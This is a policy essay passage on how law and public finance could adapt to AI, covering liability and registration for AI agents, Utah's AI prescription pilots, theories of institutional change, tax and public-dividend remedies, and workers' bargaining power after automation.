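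Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to assign legal responsibility for what AI agents do. One is for governments to require every agent that makes a contract to have a registered human or company that is liable for everything the agent does. This is simple, but courts seldom hold people responsible for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. Employers are normally liable only for what an employee had authority to do, and an instruction such as "go make $1 million" sets no clear limit on that authority.

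Governments could also treat an agent as a legal person, as they treat a corporation. People could then sue the agent itself, so it would need assets that a court could seize. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage, and its owner has put $100,000 in its account. The expected damage is $10,000, but the owner's expected loss is only $1,000, so the owner has no financial reason to spend more than $1,000 on preventing it. The law would have to require larger deposits or, as most places do for cars, insurance.

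A registered identity would also let people check an agent's record before trusting it. Hadfield and Koh ask how long such a record should last and how to stop agents from erasing or faking it. Copying makes fair records harder to keep. If one of an agent's thousand copies breaks a contract, a fair record would probably have to mark all of them, because they share the same fault. A company could also relaunch the same agent under a new name. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may need something like occupational licences for agents in fields such as law and finance.

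Strict liability for a registered company looks like the better starting point. It uses existing courts and insurers and places the cost on the party best able to test the agent. Its main disadvantage is that small firms may not be able to afford the insurance.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

A medical licence shows that a doctor has trained and passed examinations, and a board can revoke it if the doctor behaves badly. In 2024 the Utah legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend particular rules for one company while the state gathers evidence. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

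Doctronic went first, with an AI system that renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. Its contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), was signed in October 2025 and runs for 12 months, with one possible extension. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against these renewals, or certain conduct rules against the doctor named on them, but patients keep their right to sue.

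The system cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors check the system's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. In the last stage, they check only a random sample.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), explaining that doctors were still approving every renewal. The board could not stop the pilot because its role is only advisory. The department invited it to review the data and comment on future proposals.

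Other pilots followed. That month Utah approved a system from Legion Health that renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. In October Nolla Health began offering first prescriptions, which Doctronic's contract forbids. Nolla's system treats acne in adults with creams and other topical drugs, chosen only from treatments approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In a second stage covering 500, they review prescriptions daily after the system issues them, and after that they check a weekly sample. Nolla's contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. This resembles the registered-company approach to liability, in which the firm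 behind the agent answers for the agent's mistakes.

The stages resemble the training of a junior doctor. Supervisors check all of the junior's work at first and less of it as they gain confidence. But a careless junior harms only his or her own patients, whereas a fault in the software could affect every patient with the same condition. The company can also install a new model overnight, and if it does so after the first stage, doctors can learn little about the new model from the earlier checks.

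The patient numbers are also small for detecting rare harms. If there are no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and with none among 500 it could still be about 0.6 per cent. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would not be for blood thinners. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations, which is encouraging but does not show that patients got better.

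Law professor Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low-risk but warns that small permissions can quickly expand. Utah went from a contract for prescription renewals to first prescriptions in about a year. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive only their own rules, so a state waiver does not settle whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

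### How small changes become large ones

Utah changed who may authorise some prescriptions and left the purpose of medical licensing alone. Peter Hall's *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993) offers a way to grade such changes, based on British economic policy from 1970 to 1989. In a first-order change, a government adjusts an instrument it already has, as when a chancellor raises a tax rate. In a second-order change, it adopts a new instrument for the same goal, as the British Treasury did when it introduced cash limits on public spending in the 1970s. In a third-order change, the goal itself changes. Hall's example is the move from Keynesian policy, which gave priority to employment, to monetarism, which gave priority to low inflation. (Hall's numbering runs from the smallest change to the largest, so the fundamental change that the strongest calls for new institutions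 demand is third-order in this scheme.)

Officials made the smaller changes mostly by themselves. The change of goal came after the old approach had failed publicly for several years, and politicians and newspapers influenced it more than experts did. If this is typical, governments will decide that income should no longer depend on work after wages have visibly failed to support many voters, not in response to a forecast.

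In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen argue that large changes often happen without such a crisis, and they describe four ways this can happen.

| Type of change | What happens | Possible example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | A public dividend replaces unemployment insurance |
| Layering | Governments add new rules to old ones | Utah's temporary waivers |
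| Drift | Old rules stay the same while their effects change | Taxes on wages bring in a smaller share of GDP |
| Conversion | People put old rules to a new use | Courts apply employers' liability to AI agents |

How institutions change depends partly on whether opponents can block reform. Where they can, reformers tend to add new rules beside the old ones, or the old rules stay the same while their effects change. Where opponents are weak, reformers can replace rules or reinterpret them. Utah's medical board could not block the pilots, but a bill to abolish doctors' control of prescribing would probably have met much stronger resistance, which the temporary waiver avoided.

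New rules layered on old ones can grow until they matter more than the old ones. The American income tax began in 1913 as a levy on a small minority of households, and by the end of the Second World War most workers paid it. Cardozo's ruling on the Buick wheel likewise extended an old exception until it covered nearly every product. Drift is the greater danger with AI because it requires no decision. If a legislature leaves wage taxes and the rules for unemployment benefits unchanged, the welfare state will still shrink.

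### Remedies from retraining to a public dividend

Proposals for dealing with AI differ in how much they would change and in what they take for granted.

| Remedy | Depth of change | What has to remain true |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and wage insurance | More money for existing programmes, or a new instrument | Other jobs exist that pay enough to live on |
| Shorter hours with income transfers | New instruments | There is still human work, and workers can share it |
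| Taxes on consumption and capital | New balance between existing instruments | Governments can find and tax the owners of AI |
| Identity, registration and liability rules for agents | New institution built on existing courts | Courts can trace an agent to someone who can pay |
| Public dividend | New instrument, or a new goal if people can live on it | Voters can protect the payment |

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. The United States has offered it to some older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. Suppose a worker goes from $40 an hour to $25, and the insurance covers half the gap. It pays $7.50 an hour for a year or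 two while the worker gains experience in the new trade. If AI has pushed every wage down to $4, the insurance pays $18 an hour and there is no better-paid trade to move into. The insurance would then be a permanent income transfer to people who still work, and people without a job would get nothing.

Leontief's proposal to combine shorter hours with transfers assumes that the amount of human work has fallen for good. Suppose 100 people work 40 hours a week for $1,000 each, and employers then need a fifth fewer hours. They could dismiss 20 people, and the government could replace their pay for $20,000 a week. Or everyone could work 32 hours for $800 and receive a $200 transfer. This would cost the government the same, but everyone would keep a job and the experience that goes with it. People cannot always share work this way. A hospital short of surgeons gains nothing from shortening their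 week, and each extra employee brings fixed costs such as recruitment and health insurance.

Both remedies need tax revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose relying first on taxes on consumption, with taxes on ordinary capital income only in a supporting role. A constant 25 per cent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages combined with a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth, because every dollar then buys only 80 cents' worth of goods, whether its owner earned it or already had it. The tax therefore reaches people who live on their wealth, but does not penalise saving.

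A tax on investment returns penalises saving. Someone who invests $100 at 5 per cent has $432 after 30 years. If the government takes 30 per cent of each year's return, the investor ends up with $281, which is 35 per cent less. Someone who spends the $100 straight away pays none of this tax. Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for rents, meaning returns above what is needed to make an investment worthwhile, such as monopoly profits. Governments can tax rents heavily without discouraging investment, provided they can identify them.

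A consumption tax on its own would fall hard on people who have lost their wages. Korinek and Lockwood's model therefore returns the money in equal payments to everyone. If people spend $50,000 a year on average, including the tax, the 25 per cent tax raises $10,000 a person. Someone who spends $20,000 pays $4,000 in tax and receives $10,000.

Some proposals would tax AI directly. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Korinek and Lockwood accept this only when the buyer is a final consumer, because taxing a factory's or hospital's use of AI would discourage production. They would tax computing equipment and robots mainly at a later stage, when AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it themselves, for instance to build more AI. A tax on human spending would then miss most of the economy.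 They compare the problem to harvesting a growing stock, and in their simplest model the best tax is about 4 per cent of AI capital each year.

Governments could own part of AI companies instead of taxing them. Korinek and Lockwood like this partly as a form of insurance, because the shares would be worth much more if AI replaces a lot of labour and would earn little if AI disappoints, when the government has little need of the money. The usual model is Alaska, whose voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received an equal yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, found that the dividend had no effect on total employment,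 though more people worked part-time.

Paying people enough to live on would need a much larger fund. Paying $20,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $6.8 trillion. A fund that paid out 5 per cent of its value each year would need to hold $136 trillion, which is most of the net wealth of American households. Alaska had an advantage because the state already owned the oil. A government that wants a similar stake in AI has to buy it, tax companies to pay for it or take shares in return for something the companies need, such as land or permits. A small fund started now could grow with the industry, but a government that waits until wages have collapsed would have to buy at much higher prices or expropriate the owners.

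### Whether adapting existing institutions is enough

The best-known case for adaptation is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and over a similar number of decades. An invention becomes useful only after companies turn it into products and people and organisations learn to use them, and safety rules slow this process most where mistakes are dangerous. They expect that as machines take over more tasks, a growing share of human work will be specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They therefore oppose drastic measures based on speculative risks and favour resilience, meaning stronger institutions that can handle many kinds of problem as they appear.

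AI has advanced quickly since they wrote, but their argument is mainly about adoption, which has been slow. In late 2026 a quarter of American workplaces used AI, few had redesigned their work, and productivity gains were small. The Utah pilots also fit the argument, since doctors supervised the systems closely and the state kept most of its existing law.

The main reason to doubt that adoption will stay slow is the drop-in worker, an AI agent that could take over a person's job with little preparation. If such agents become reliable enough to work unsupervised, a firm could replace people much faster than factory owners rebuilt their plants around electric motors. Supervising agents would provide many jobs only as long as checking their work takes a lot of human time, and companies have a strong incentive to reduce that time.

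Precedent also supports the case for adaptation less strongly than its supporters sometimes suggest. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as another stage in a long industrial revolution and scorns predictions that superintelligence will sweep away human institutions. But it also notes that steam and electricity arrived alongside profound changes in how people organised economic and political life, including modern bureaucracies and mass schooling. A technology can therefore be part of a long industrial revolution and still require new institutions.

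Hyperdimensional's *The Future and Its Friends* argues for building some institutions from scratch. Institutions rest on unstated assumptions about what is easy and what is hard, and technology changes both. Nobody would bake a thousand cakes a day by setting up a thousand home kitchens with a baker in each, but the essay argues that laboratories expand science in roughly that way. The essay predicts that governments and firms will reform some institutions, add new ones on top of others and let competition destroy the rest. Its main worry is that people will protect existing institutions by law. A reader's comment under the essay makes a good objection: an institution may be working badly for reasons unrelated to AI, and rebuilding it around AI could make it less accountable.

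Most of the disagreement is about speed. If AI takes over work across several decades, governments can add new rules to old ones, see what works and raise consumption taxes gradually. If it takes five years, the slowest remedies will not be ready. A public fund needs years to grow, a reliable register of AI agents needs agreement between countries, and Hall's history suggests that governments change their policy goals only after existing policies fail. Adapting existing institutions fits the evidence up to late 2026, but that is a poor reason to delay the few measures that take a long time to set up and would cost little if AI takes over work slowly.

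### Bargaining power after automation

People who expect to reform institutions later assume they will still have the power to do so. The West Coast dockworkers won their compensation fund in 1960, while they could still stop the ports. Suppose a strike costs a company $1 million a day. If AI does nine tenths of the work and can continue without the strikers, the same strike costs $100,000 a day. But if the AI's work depends on the tenth that people still do, the strike still costs $1 million a day, and fewer workers share any gains.

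Workers' bargaining power may rise before it collapses, as wages do in Korinek and Suh's model. Workers would then have the most power to demand a new system when they were best paid and had the least reason to demand one.

Leicht compares three views of what would happen after full automation. On the most cynical view, rights and welfare states are really the product of hard bargaining, and owners of AI would drop them once they no longer needed workers. Consumers could not stop this, because if their spending came from welfare payments, the payers would have no reason to continue the payments. On the optimistic view, societies have shared more as they have grown richer and would keep doing so, at little cost once AI had made goods cheap. Leicht rejects both and expects existing institutions to work quite well at first and then slowly decay.

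Leicht argues that people support welfare partly because they can imagine needing it themselves. If a few owners never worked alongside everyone else, they might come to see benefits as a gift to strangers. Leicht cites the American cuts to foreign aid as evidence that even small, useful payments are vulnerable when recipients have no leverage. By the time the decay became obvious, it might be too late to reverse. Leicht therefore wants automation to go no faster than institutions can adapt, though he would rather speed up institutions than slow AI.

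Pensioners are a good counterexample to the thin-covering view. They cannot strike, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group, because they vote in large numbers. But most voters expect to grow old, and most pensioners have paid contributions, so the example also supports Leicht's point about shared experience. It does not show how voters would treat people who had never worked.

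Foreigners who receive aid cannot vote in the country that pays for it, so their treatment is a poor guide to how a democracy would treat its own citizens. But citizens' votes could lose some of their influence. A government funded by taxes on millions of workers depends on their cooperation, while one funded by taxes on a handful of AI companies may listen more to the companies.

Alaska provides a partial test, since its residents receive the dividend without working for it and can defend it only with their votes. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend had to compete with other spending each year. Politicians have argued over its size ever since. The fund's principal has survived because the constitution forbids the legislature to spend it. People who worry about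 losing their leverage therefore have a reason to put public ownership into constitutions, or shares into individuals' names, while their labour still gives them some.
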